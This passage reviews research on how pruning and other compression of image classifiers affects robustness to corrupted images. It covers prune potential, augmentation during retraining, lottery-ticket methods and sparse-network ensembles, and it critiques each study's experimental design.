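Hooker and colleagues chose a few sparsities and measured how much accuracy networks lost at each one. Liebenwein and colleagues instead fixed the amount of accuracy a network may lose and looked for the highest sparsity that stays within that limit, first on clean images and then on each corruption. In most of their networks, the sparsities for clean and corrupted images differed, so pruning did not harm both equally. A network that could lose 85% of its weights without harm on clean images could lose almost none before it got worse on noisy ones.

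### Pruning in repeated cycles

The ImageNet experiment pruned networks gradually within a single training run. Liebenwein and colleagues instead use the older method of Han and colleagues, which repeatedly prunes and retrains a trained network. Each cycle masks a fixed percentage of the remaining weights or filters, choosing those with the lowest scores, and then retrains the rest for as long as the original training took, with the same settings.

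If each cycle removes a fraction $r$ of what is left, the sparsity after $n$ cycles is $1-(1-r)^n$. Removing 15% at a time, for example, gives 56% sparsity after five cycles and 80% after ten.

This recipe takes a lot of computation. ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, trains for 182 passes over the training data in every cycle, and the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) returns to its high starting value each time. Other researchers have used this restart, known as learning-rate rewinding, to find robust sparse networks.

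The experiments compare four ways of scoring:

| Method | Removes | Score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight thresholding | Weights | Absolute value of the weight | Across the whole network |
| SiPP | Weights | Absolute value of the weight times its input | Across the whole network |
| Filter thresholding | Filters | Sum of the filter's absolute weights | Within each layer, with the same percentage removed from each |
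| PFP | Filters | Largest effect of the filter's output on the next layer | Within each layer, with percentages set by an error bound |

SiPP and PFP estimate typical inputs from a small batch of images. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and usually multiplies an input of 5, while another is 0.3 and usually multiplies an input of 0.2. Their contributions are 0.5 and 0.06. Weight thresholding would remove the first weight, and SiPP would remove the second.

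### The definition of prune potential

Liebenwein and colleagues define the prune potential of a network with weights $\theta$ on images from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as

$$P(\theta,\mathcal{D})=\max_{c}\; 1-\frac{\|c\|_0}{\|\theta\|_0}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(y,f_{c\odot\hat\theta}(x))-\ell(y,f_{\theta}(x))\big]\le\delta .$$

Here $c$ is the mask, $\hat\theta$ is the retrained weights, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts nonzero entries, so the quantity to maximize is the sparsity. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, so the expectation is the difference in error rate between the pruned network and its dense parent. The margin $\delta$ is 0.5 percentage points. The maximum is over only the masks that the pruning cycles produce, because there are too many possible masks to try them all.

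Repeated cycles of pruning by weight thresholding can remove 84.9% of ResNet-20's weights before its error on clean images rises by more than half a percentage point. This share, called the prune potential, falls to an average of 66.7% on corrupted images, measured separately for each corruption at severity 3. The network therefore needs 15.1% of its weights for clean images and an average of 33.3% for corrupted ones, or 2.2 times as many.

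The table gives prune potentials for the two thresholding methods. The "worst" column shows the lowest potential on any single corruption.

| Network | Training data | Weights, clean | Weights, corrupted | Weights, worst | Filters, clean | Filters, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% | 85.4% | 66.3% |
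| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% | 53.1% | 33.5% |

Percentage points are a poor guide to how much these differences matter. VGG16's weight-pruning potential falls by 17.1 points, slightly less than ResNet-20's 18.2, but the share of weights VGG16 keeps rises from 2.0% to 19.1%, nearly ten times as many. ResNet-18's filter-pruning potential hardly falls, but only because the network could lose very few filters even on clean images. DenseNet22, another CIFAR-10 network, is an exception that the table omits. Its filter-pruning potential is higher on corrupted images (58.2%) than on clean ones (47.4%).

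The measured gap for ResNet-101 is probably smaller than the true one. To save computation, Liebenwein and colleagues stopped pruning their ImageNet networks at around 80–90% sparsity. At 81.6% sparsity, the weight-pruned ResNet-101 still made fewer errors on clean images than the unpruned network, so it could presumably have been pruned further.

Most of the zero prune potentials occur under noise. ResNet-20's prune potential is zero or nearly zero for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, the same three corruptions that did the most damage to the pruned ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Under JPEG compression, its accuracy falls with sparsity much as it does on clean images. The average of 66.7% is therefore not a safe sparsity for ResNet-20, because a network pruned that far would exceed the margin on all three kinds of noise.

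### What a half-point threshold hides

A prune potential of zero means that every pruned version's error exceeded the dense network's by more than the margin, even if only slightly. Suppose a dense network has 30% error on noisy images, and its error rises to 30.6% in the first pruning cycle and stays there until the network is 85% sparse. Its prune potential is zero. If the error had risen to 30.4% instead, the potential would be 85%. That difference of 0.2 percentage points is 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

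Differences of that size can easily arise by chance. If exactly one of the two networks, the pruned one or its parent, is correct on 10% of the images, the choice of test images alone gives the difference between their error rates a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Training adds further variation, and each CIFAR-10 experiment had only three repetitions.

The choice of margin doesn't fully explain the differences between corruptions, however. When Liebenwein and colleagues recalculated ResNet-20's potentials with margins from 0 to 5 points, the potentials necessarily rose with the margin, but the large differences remained.

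Their other measure, the difference in excess error, better reflects the size of the damage. For ResNet-20, averaged over the corruptions, it grew with sparsity to about 2 points with weight pruning and 3 with filter pruning. This is similar to the 3.4-point average for the ResNet-50s at 90% sparsity, although individual noise corruptions did far more damage to those networks. The average damage is therefore modest, and a prune potential of zero doesn't mean that accuracy collapsed.

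How far a network can be pruned before it fails also depends on the parent it is compared with. The dense parent trains once, while the pruned network trains again in every pruning cycle, and the extra training seems to help. After losing 97.9% of its weights, VGG16 had a clean error about one percentage point lower than its parent's, so its clean error could rise by about 1.5 points before reaching the threshold. A dense network retrained for the same number of cycles would be a fairer reference.

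### Why the wide network barely suffers

WRN16-8 is a wide residual network with 16 layers and eight times as many channels per layer as the basic design. It tolerates exactly as much weight pruning as VGG16 on clean images, but the two networks differ on corrupted images. WRN16-8 can still lose 95.7% of its weights on corrupted images, and 90.0% on the corruption that limits pruning most.

Liebenwein and colleagues suggest two reasons. In a wide layer, noise may spread over many channels, so that each carries only a little of it. A network with fewer layers also has fewer opportunities to amplify noise from one layer to the next. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate either. VGG16 also has wide layers, with up to 512 channels, and its potential falls sharply. ResNet-101 is very deep, yet its potential falls by less than five points on average, though it still falls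 to zero on at least one type of corruption. Testing the explanation would require varying width and depth separately within one family of networks.

The advantage also depends on what the pruning method removes. With filter thresholding, which deletes whole channels, WRN16-8 falls from 86.2% to 75.7%. With PFP, which removes more from some layers than from others, it falls only from 86.9% to 86.6%. Removing the same percentage of filters from every layer may be part of the problem, much as uniform pruning was in the experiments on bias.

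### Adding corruptions during retraining

Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with corrupted training images to test whether this could make pruned networks robust. The main text refers to nine corruptions, but the appendix lists eight plus the option of leaving the image clean. The code picked one of these nine options at random each time it loaded an image, both when training the parent network and when retraining the pruned one.

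| Family | Used in training | Held out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Impulse, shot | Gaussian |
| Blur | Motion, zoom | Defocus, glass |
| Weather | Snow | Brightness, fog, frost |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate | JPEG |

The prune potential of weight pruning improved greatly after training with corruptions. The next table compares prune potentials on corrupted test images after ordinary training with those on the held-out images after training with corruptions.

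| Network | Weights, ordinary | Weights, augmented | Weights, worst, ordinary | Weights, worst, augmented | Filters, ordinary | Filters, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 66.7% | 84.7% | 0% | 72.6% | 55.3% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-110 | 77.9% | 93.2% | 0% | 88.7% | 68.5% | 81.7% |
| VGG16 | 80.9% | 97.0% | 0% | 96.8% | 66.3% | 41.5% |
| DenseNet22 | 76.0% | 72.7% | 24.9% | 51.8% | 58.2% | 20.0% |
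| WRN16-8 | 95.7% | 97.0% | 90.0% | 96.8% | 75.7% | 64.8% |

The averages are not strictly comparable, because two of the three harmful noise types moved from the test set to the training set. But Gaussian noise stayed in the test set, and ResNet-20's potential on it must have risen from about zero to at least 72.6%, because that was the lowest value for any held-out corruption. The difference in excess error also stopped growing with sparsity for most of the networks, though it still grew somewhat for ResNet-20.

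With filter thresholding, however, augmentation reduced prune potential for four of the five networks in the table, and VGG16 still had a potential of zero on its worst corruption. Prune potential compares each network with its own parent, and the new parents set a higher standard because they had trained on corruptions. The fall therefore doesn't mean that augmentation made the filter-pruned networks less accurate on corrupted images. One likely reason for it is that classifying both clean and corrupted images is harder, which leaves fewer filters that can be removed.

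The experiment's main weakness is that every held-out corruption belongs to a family the network saw in training. Liebenwein and colleagues acknowledge this and expect larger losses on corruptions of a different kind. Training on impulse and shot noise, for example, prepares a network well for Gaussian noise, but perhaps not for lens flare.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, give good evidence that such similarity matters, although they studied dense networks. They represented each image transformation $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained classifier. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

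$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the scheme's augmentations, and the expectation averages over random versions of the corruption. The minimum is there because a network needs only a few similar training images to benefit. Across 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance went with lower error on most of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

They then built a new set of corruptions that were very different from the standard ones but equally hard for a network with ordinary training, whose error was 27.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 27.1% on the new set. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, lowered the error to 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C but only to 16.0% on the new set, a reduction about 30% smaller. If pruned networks behave similarly, the prune potentials measured after augmented training are too high for unfamiliar corruptions.

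Augmentation has improved since then. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, also with dense networks, by adding artificially generated training images and giving some of the pictures the texture of paintings.

### Pruning with broader augmentation

Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs*, avoided training on the test corruptions. They instead combined AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through an image-processing network with randomly altered weights. They tested on 100 ImageNet classes. The error rates below are plain averages, not scaled by a reference model's error rates.

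| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean error | Corrupted error | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, dense | 22.4 | 6.2% | 20.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, half its weights pruned | 11.1 | 7.3% | 20.8% | 45.0% |
| ResNet-18, dense | 11.2 | 13.0% | 28.0% | 53.6% |

Pruning half the weights raised the error by 1.1 points on clean images and 0.2 points on corrupted ones, a difference in excess error of −0.9. By this measure the pruned network was slightly more robust than the unpruned one. But on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes, the error rose by 4.1 points. The augmentation seems to have protected the pruned network better against corruptions than against this different kind of shift.

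The last row shows how a large pruned network compares with a small dense one on corrupted images, a question the ImageNet pruning experiment left open. The pruned ResNet-50 had about as many weights as the small dense network, but its error was 7.2 points lower. Some of that advantage may come from training data, because the ResNet-50 appears to be a publicly released model trained on all of ImageNet. Hoffmann and colleagues also removed about 90% of a ResNet-18's weights with little loss of robustness, but removing filters did more harm.

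Augmentation also helps filter-pruned networks in object detection. In *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Cygert and Czyżewski (2021) removed half the filters from a network that locates cars, pedestrians and other objects in street scenes. On weather corruptions, its mean average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, was 0.105. Training with noise, blur and colour changes raised this to 0.243, above the 0.152 of a dense network trained without them. Some of the weather corruptions, changes in brightness and contrast, were also part of the colour augmentation, although the paper describes the weather group as unseen in training.

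### Implicit regularization and the advice not to prune

Liebenwein and colleagues explain their results by implicit regularization. Networks with far more weights than they need could memorize their training images, but ordinary training tends to produce solutions that also work on new images. Earlier research suggests that this tendency grows with the number of weights. In their explanation, pruning would weaken the tendency, and data augmentation, a form of explicit regularization, could compensate, but only for the kinds of image changes it includes.

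In the augmentation experiment, a ResNet-20 with about 85% of its weights removed could stay within half a point of the unpruned network on held-out corruptions, so it has enough weights to handle them. This result doesn't fit well with the explanation Hooker and colleagues favour, a pure shortage of capacity, though that explanation may fit filter pruning.

The result is much weaker evidence for implicit regularization, which nobody measured in these experiments. A simpler explanation is that retraining on clean images does not train the network to preserve whatever made its parent tolerant of noise. Both explanations predict that augmentation will help. One could separate them by training the parent with corruptions, then retraining one pruned copy with corruptions and another without, whereas the original experiment used corruptions at both stages.

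A pruned network can evidently be less robust than the dense network it was pruned from and still classify images in much the same way. Liebenwein and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 images to the 10% of pixels that mattered most to a dense network. Networks pruned from it could still classify these images confidently, but a separately trained dense network could not. On noisy images, the pruned networks' predictions also agreed more with the original network's than the separately trained network's did.

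The paper advises engineers not to prune if unexpected shifts may occur in use, to prune moderately if they know some of the shifts in advance, and to prune fully only if they can account for all of them in training. It also advises them to use augmentation when retraining and to set aside some types of corruption for testing, just as they set aside test images.

The advice about testing is sound, but the first rule is too strict. Unexpected shifts may occur in almost any outdoor use, so taken literally the rule would forbid pruning for most cameras and vehicles. It also assumes that the device has enough memory for the dense network. If it does not, the alternative may be a smaller dense network, which the comparison between ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 suggests can be considerably worse. Average losses of two or three points do not justify a general ban either, although a device that often works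 in low light would need a separate test on noise.

### A later study that found no harm

In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion about post-hoc pruning, which starts from a trained network. They write in their abstract that pruning substantially improves robustness to natural corruptions, and Da Silva and colleagues repeat this claim. The paper's detailed findings support only the weaker claim that pruning does not reduce this robustness.

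In one study, researchers pruned VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 in steps of 10%, up to 70%, and fine-tuned each for 40 epochs at a constant low learning rate. They then measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at each severity, averaged over all 15 corruptions. The pruned networks did about as well as the originals or better, except ResNet-164, which began to lose accuracy at about 60% channel pruning.

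The clearer improvement was in calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If a network is 90% confident on average about a group of pictures but labels only 80% of them correctly, the gap is 10 points. The expected calibration error sorts the test images into groups by confidence and averages the gaps,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big| ,$$

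where $n_m$ is the number of images in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. On clean images, weight pruning reduced this error at every sparsity. Removing filters or channels reduced it or left it about the same up to 40 or 50%, depending on the network. On corrupted images the pruned networks were about as well calibrated as the originals or better. But calibration got far worse for all of them as severity increased, with errors more than 400% higher at the top level. Better calibration is useful in a vehicle that must recognize when its classifier is unsure, but it doesn't mean that the classifier gets more corrupted images right.

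The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Mitra and colleagues pruned only up to 70% sparsity. In the earlier study, the average prune potential for weight pruning on corrupted images was 80.9% for VGG16 and 77.9% for ResNet-110, so pruning to 70% should do little damage on average.

Averaging could also hide a loss on noise. If pruning lowered accuracy by four points on each of the three noise corruptions and didn't change it on the other twelve, average accuracy would fall by only 0.8 points, which would look like no change on a graph with accuracies from below 55% to above 80%. Under the half-point rule, the same network would have a prune potential of zero for all three noise corruptions.

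ResNet-110 stayed robust when Mitra and colleagues pruned its filters, but this was barely a test because they removed so little of the network. They pruned only the first layer of each block in the first of three stages, and their "70%" refers to the filters in those layers. In the standard design, the three stages have 18 blocks each, with 16, 32 and 64 channels, and the first stage holds only about 5% of the weights. Removing 70% of those filters, along with the weights applied to their outputs, eliminates roughly 3% of the network.

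The pruned networks that did better than the originals may have done so because they were fine-tuned for another 40 passes. They were not compared with a dense network given the same additional training. The same doubt applies to the results of Da Silva and colleagues, whose networks at 50% sparsity had an average mCE of 88.0 on CIFAR-10-C relative to the uncompressed versions, but also had higher clean accuracy.

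The failure of the channel-pruned ResNet-164 fits the earlier results on width. Mitra and colleagues suspect that the information a network needs to cope with corruption is spread over many channels, so narrow networks have less of it to spare. They too compared different designs rather than varying the width of a single design.

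## Sparse networks found by lottery-ticket methods

The pruned networks in the ImageNet and prune-potential experiments lost accuracy on noisy images, but the pruning methods could have caused this rather than sparsity itself. James Diffenderfer, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argue for this explanation in *A Winning Hand*. They compressed the same networks in six ways, and some of the sparse networks classified corrupted images better than the dense originals.

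A CARD is a compact, accurate and robust deep neural network. According to the CARD hypothesis, if a network starts with enough surplus weights, a suitable method can compress it without reducing its accuracy on clean or corrupted images, and may even improve both. A few good sparse networks are enough to support the hypothesis, but it is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how many weights are enough or which methods are suitable. A defender can always blame a failure on too small a network or the wrong method.

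### Lottery tickets

Four of the six methods come from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. As *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* explains, the hypothesis is that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from those same weights, in at most the same number of steps. The subnetwork is called a "winning ticket" because its starting weights happened to suit the task.

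The usual way to find such a network is iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding. It repeats the cycle of training and pruning that Liebenwein and colleagues used, but resets the surviving weights to their original random values before each new round of training (*Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, 2023). With larger networks, the weights often have to return to their values from early in training instead. Either way, only the pruning mask carries over from one cycle to the next.

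Researchers disagree about whether the starting weights matter. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, cites experiments in which sparse networks did just as well when trained from new random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021) attribute the disagreement to inconsistent experimental setups and definitions of a winning ticket.

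### The six compression methods

| Group | Method | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Fine-tuning | Train for 160 passes through the data, remove all the unwanted weights at once, then train for 40 more passes at a low learning rate |
| Traditional | Gradual magnitude pruning | Remove the smallest weights little by little during training |
| Rewinding | Weight rewinding | Train fully, remove 20% of the remaining weights, return the others and the learning rate to their early values, and repeat |
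| Rewinding | Learning-rate rewinding | Do the same, but let the weights keep their trained values |
| Initialization | Edge-popup | Select a subnetwork of the random starting weights and never train the weights |
| Initialization | Biprop | Do the same, and reduce the selected weights to two possible values |

Edge-popup gives every weight a score and runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights. Training changes only the scores, so the weights keep their random values and the network learns by changing which ones it uses. For example, if a layer has four weights with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and the target sparsity is 50%, the layer uses the first and fourth weights. If training then raises the second score to 0.8, the second weight replaces the fourth.

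Biprop adds binarization to this search, so each remaining weight needs only one bit. In most of these experiments, edge-popup also started from weights with two possible values, so it produced binary networks too. Binarization doesn't seem to be what makes these networks robust, because edge-popup with full-precision weights also beat the dense networks on corrupted images.

### Results on CIFAR-10-C

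In their main experiment, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested six methods on five architectures, all similar to VGG or ResNet, at sparsities of 50, 60, 80, 90 and 95%. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 for each combination, or 750 compressed networks in total, and compared them with five dense networks per architecture on all 15 main corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. All six methods could remove a larger share of weights from some layers than from others.

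Fine-tuning and gradual pruning reduced accuracy on corrupted images, mostly at high sparsities. Both kinds of rewinding moderately improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Edge-popup and biprop improved accuracy on corrupted images more, but often had slightly lower accuracy on clean ones.

A later experiment in the paper gives exact figures, averaged over three networks. The table shows those for ResNet-18 trained without augmentation against corruptions. The differences in excess error are calculated from the accuracies, and negative values mean the compressed network has less excess error.

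| Method | Clean, 90% sparse | Corrupted, 90% sparse | Difference in excess error | Clean, 95% sparse | Corrupted, 95% sparse | Difference in excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 95.1% | 73.7% | 0 | 95.1% | 73.7% | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1% | 71.5% | 1.2 | 93.4% | 68.0% | 4.0 |
| Gradual pruning | 94.0% | 72.9% | −0.3 | 93.9% | 73.0% | −0.5 |
| Weight rewinding | 95.2% | 74.3% | −0.5 | 95.1% | 74.3% | −0.6 |
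| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.6% | 76.1% | −1.9 | 95.7% | 75.6% | −1.3 |
| Edge-popup | 94.1% | 76.0% | −3.3 | 92.7% | 73.4% | −2.1 |
| Biprop | 93.6% | 74.6% | −2.4 | 92.1% | 73.4% | −2.7 |

Only fine-tuning at 95% sparsity clearly fails. Gradual magnitude pruning, the method behind the large losses on ImageNet, does almost no extra harm on corrupted images on CIFAR-10. At 95% sparsity it lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on corrupted images and 1.2 on clean ones, whereas the 90%-sparse ResNet-50s on ImageNet lost an average of 3.4 more points on corrupted images than on clean ones. The two versions of the method differ, since Hooker and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer. But CIFAR-10 is also a much easier task, which leaves a network with more surplus weights. The comparison therefore supports the part of the CARD hypothesis about surplus weights better than the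 claim that earlier researchers chose the wrong method.

The gains from edge-popup and biprop are largely on noisy images. At 90% sparsity, the best of these networks correctly classified 60.7% of images with Gaussian noise, compared with 46.5% for the dense network and 47.6% for learning-rate rewinding. On images with altered contrast, they were about as accurate as the dense network.

These methods also need a large starting network. In ResNeXt-29, which has fewer than half as many weights as ResNet-18, edge-popup at 95% sparsity lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 91.5% on clean images and from 71.2% to 69.0% on corrupted images. Learning-rate rewinding still raised accuracy on corrupted images slightly, to 72.1%.

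### The Fourier heatmap test

CIFAR-10-C covers only some of the ways in which an image can change. To test more of them, the researchers used a method that Yin and colleagues had introduced in 2019. It relies on Fourier analysis, which represents an image as a sum of striped patterns. Wide stripes are low frequencies and make up the broad areas of light and dark, while narrow stripes are high frequencies and make up fine detail. The test has four steps:

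1. Choose a frequency $(i,j)$ and create its striped pattern $U_{i,j}$.
2. Add the pattern to every test image $X$, giving $X_{i,j} = X + r\,\varepsilon\,U_{i,j}$. Here $\varepsilon$ sets the strength, and $r$ is randomly $1$ or $-1$, chosen separately for each colour channel.
3. Measure the network's error rate on the altered images.
4. Colour the point $(i,j)$ on a map according to the error rate, then repeat for every other frequency.

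The centre of the heatmap shows how well the network tolerates wide stripes, and the edges show how well it tolerates narrow ones. Subtracting the dense network's heatmap shows where compression helped or hurt.

Diffenderfer and colleagues ran the test at three strengths. With Conv8, a small VGG-style network, at 80% sparsity, the traditional methods raised the error rate at more frequencies than the other methods did, by 10 percentage points at some of them. Rewinding lowered the error rate by small to moderate amounts at many frequencies. Edge-popup and biprop lowered it at almost every frequency, by up to 50 points.

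The 50-point figure is not a fair measure of pruning's effect because the dense and sparse networks were trained differently. The dense Conv8 networks used the Adam optimizer with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. The sparse ones used a different optimizer and weight decay, which keeps weights small and could by itself make a network less sensitive to added stripes.

The ResNet-18 heatmaps are a better comparison, because the dense and sparse versions both used weight decay and the same type of optimizer. They also show better results for rewinding and the initialization methods. The networks still don't match exactly, since the rewound ones used the original ResNet-18 design and the dense ones used a later variant. The researchers chose the variant because it was more accurate and robust, so the mismatch probably helps the dense networks.

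A heatmap shows which changes a network tolerates but not why. Several members of the team looked for a reason in a follow-up study, *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022). They pruned three architectures with the same six methods and measured properties such as how strongly small changes to an image affect the network's output. None of these properties consistently predicted accuracy on corrupted images. They did confirm that edge-popup and biprop help with high-frequency corruptions such as noise. Among these networks, higher clean accuracy sometimes went with lower accuracy on such corruptions, the reverse of the usual pattern.

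### Do rewound networks just train longer?

Rewinding takes far more training than the dense network gets. If full training takes $T$ passes and each cycle rewinds to pass $r$, then $n$ cycles of pruning take a total of

$$(n+1)T - nr$$

passes. With $T = 160$, $r = 12$ and the 13 cycles needed for 95% sparsity, this comes to 2,084 passes, thirteen times as many as the dense network's 160. Edge-popup and biprop are much cheaper, at 250 passes.

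Diffenderfer and colleagues recognized this problem and tried to find out which part of the procedure was responsible. They began with a ResNet-18 fine-tuned at 95% sparsity, which scored 68.0% on corrupted images, and changed its training in stages:

| Training of the 95%-sparse network | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Longer fine-tuning after pruning | 70.9% |
| Longer fine-tuning with learning-rate rewinding | 72.6% |
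| Learning-rate rewinding, with the pruning spread over four or more cycles | At least 75% |

The paper's conclusion that pruning in several cycles is essential is uncertain, because each extra cycle also adds training. One cycle takes 308 passes through the training data and four take 752, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of gradual pruning from the benefit of longer training. The right comparison would have been a dense network trained for 752 passes, with the learning rate restarting at the same points. Without it, we don't know whether a sparse network trained by rewinding is more robust than a dense network trained for as long.

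Weight rewinding resets the weights after each cycle, so the final weights have trained for only 160 passes, the same as the dense network's, and only the choice of mask benefits from the earlier cycles. At 90% sparsity, these networks beat the dense ones by 0.6 points on corrupted images, compared with 2.4 points for learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights. Perhaps three-quarters of the 2.4-point gain therefore depends on keeping those weights. The remaining 0.6 points could easily be random variation, since each figure averages only three networks.

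### Ensembles of sparse networks

Because a network with only 5% of its weights leaves room in memory for several others, Diffenderfer and colleagues combined two, four or six sparse networks into ensembles, which they call CARD-Decks. They trained half of the networks in each ensemble with AugMix and half on images with added Gaussian noise. The simpler version of the ensemble averages the class probabilities from all its networks. The other uses only the networks whose training images most resemble the current test images.

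To judge the resemblance, the code computes each image's power spectrum, which gives the strength of the stripes at each frequency, averaged over all directions. It then takes the reciprocal of each value. This gives more influence to the high frequencies, where the two kinds of training images differ most. Writing $F$ for the result, the distance between an augmentation $a$ and a batch of 100 test images $Y_1,\dots,Y_{100}$ is

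$$d(a)=\min_{1\le i\le 5000}\left\|\frac{F(X_i^a)}{\|F(X_i^a)\|}-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\frac{F(Y_j)}{\|F(Y_j)\|}\right\| ,$$

where $X_1^a,\dots,X_{5000}^a$ are stored training images with that augmentation. The ensemble runs only the networks trained with the closer augmentation, which halves the computation.

The choice is usually good. The code selected the noise-trained networks for all images with Gaussian or impulse noise, and the AugMix networks for all images with fog, snow or motion blur. It also selected AugMix for JPEG compression, although the noise-trained networks did better there. All 100 images in a batch had the same corruption, which is a practical limitation. A drone flying through steady fog might supply such a batch, but an online service that receives pictures from many people would not.

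The best ensemble had six WideResNet-18 networks of twice the usual width, pruned to 95% sparsity with learning-rate rewinding. Its 92.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was a record at the time. The next table shows the steps from a single dense network of the same design to this ensemble.

| System | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Gain on corrupted images, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network, no added augmentation | 95.2% | 74.6% | |
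| Dense network with AugMix | 95.6% | 89.3% | 14.7 |
| One sparse network with AugMix | 96.5% | 90.8% | 1.5 |
| Six sparse networks, all averaged | 96.6% | 92.7% | 1.9 |
| Six sparse networks, chosen by similarity | 96.8% | 92.75% | 0.05 |

Augmentation accounts for about four-fifths of the total gain. Pruning adds 1.5 points, some or all of which could come from the longer training that rewinding involves. Combining six networks adds another 1.9 points. Choosing among them by similarity adds almost nothing, although it added one point when the ensemble had only two networks. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on corruption robustness, accordingly lists this work among methods that combine augmentations through ensembles.

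The ensemble's gain is also questionable because its training used Gaussian noise, one of the 15 test corruptions, which are not meant for training. The experiment has no ensemble of dense networks, so it doesn't show that sparse networks combine better than dense ones. The sparse networks' advantage is that six of them take up about 54 megabytes, compared with 179 for a single dense network.

On CIFAR-100-C, the same kind of ensemble reached 71.3%, compared with 66.1% for one dense network trained with AugMix and 65.14% for the previous record. Averaging all six networks gave 71.1%, so choosing networks by similarity again added little.

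Augmentation also reduces the benefit of sparsity. Without it, learning-rate rewinding at 90% sparsity raised ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images by 2.4 points, and edge-popup raised it by 2.3. When both the sparse and dense networks were trained with AugMix, rewinding's gain shrank to 0.6 points, and edge-popup did 1.3 points worse than the dense network. Edge-popup's tolerance of noise apparently helps less when augmentation already provides much of it.

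The binary ensembles reportedly use even less memory. Six edge-popup networks scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10-C with a reported size of 1.67 megabytes, about a hundredth of the dense network's. That size includes one bit for each remaining weight but leaves out the record of which weights remain. Each network keeps 2.2 million of 44.7 million weights. Recording an irregular selection of 5% takes at least 0.29 bits per original weight, or about 12.8 million bits per network, nearly six times as much as the remaining weights take. With this included, the ensemble would be about 16 times smaller than the dense network, not more than 100 times smaller. The paper notes that achieving its theoretical savings would require specialized hardware.

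The ensemble no longer holds the record. Siedel and colleagues reached 93.54% with dense networks in 2025, compared with the ensemble's 92.78% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2022. NoisyMix, a 2022 training method that combines augmentation with injected noise, ties the ensemble on that leaderboard using one dense WideResNet-28-4. In its standard design, that network has about 5.8 million weights, fewer than half of the 13.4 million that remain in the six sparse networks.

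### What the theorems prove

*A Winning Hand* also includes a theorem about binary networks, adapted from earlier work on biprop. Take a dense network with $\ell$ layers of width $w$ and bounded weights, and suppose that it is already accurate and robust. A random binary network with $2\ell$ layers and a width of order

$$\frac{\ell w^{3/2}}{\varepsilon}+\ell w\log\frac{\ell w}{\delta}$$

then contains, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a subnetwork whose output differs from the dense network's by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the two networks will classify almost all images in the same way, so the subnetwork will be about as robust as the dense one.

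The theorem is much weaker than the experimental claim. It shows that a good subnetwork exists, but not that edge-popup, biprop or any other method will find it. It also requires an enormous random network. For a dense network with 10 layers of width 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term alone gives a width of 100,000, ignoring an unknown constant, whereas the sparse networks in the experiments came from networks of the original size. The theorem also guarantees only that the subnetwork can imitate the dense network, so it can't explain why a sparse network would be more robust.

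A theorem about the ensembles limits how much robustness a network can lose when test images differ from its training images. The limit is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of images, roughly the average change per image needed to turn one set into the other. Robustness here means the average distance from a corrupted image to the nearest image the network misclassifies, not accuracy on corrupted images. The researchers conclude that an ensemble with a good selection rule is provably better than a single network. But the theorem only improves the worst-case guarantee, and a network with a weaker guarantee can still do better in practice. The theorem applies equally to dense networks, so it isn't evidence that compression helps.

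### ImageNet and later tests

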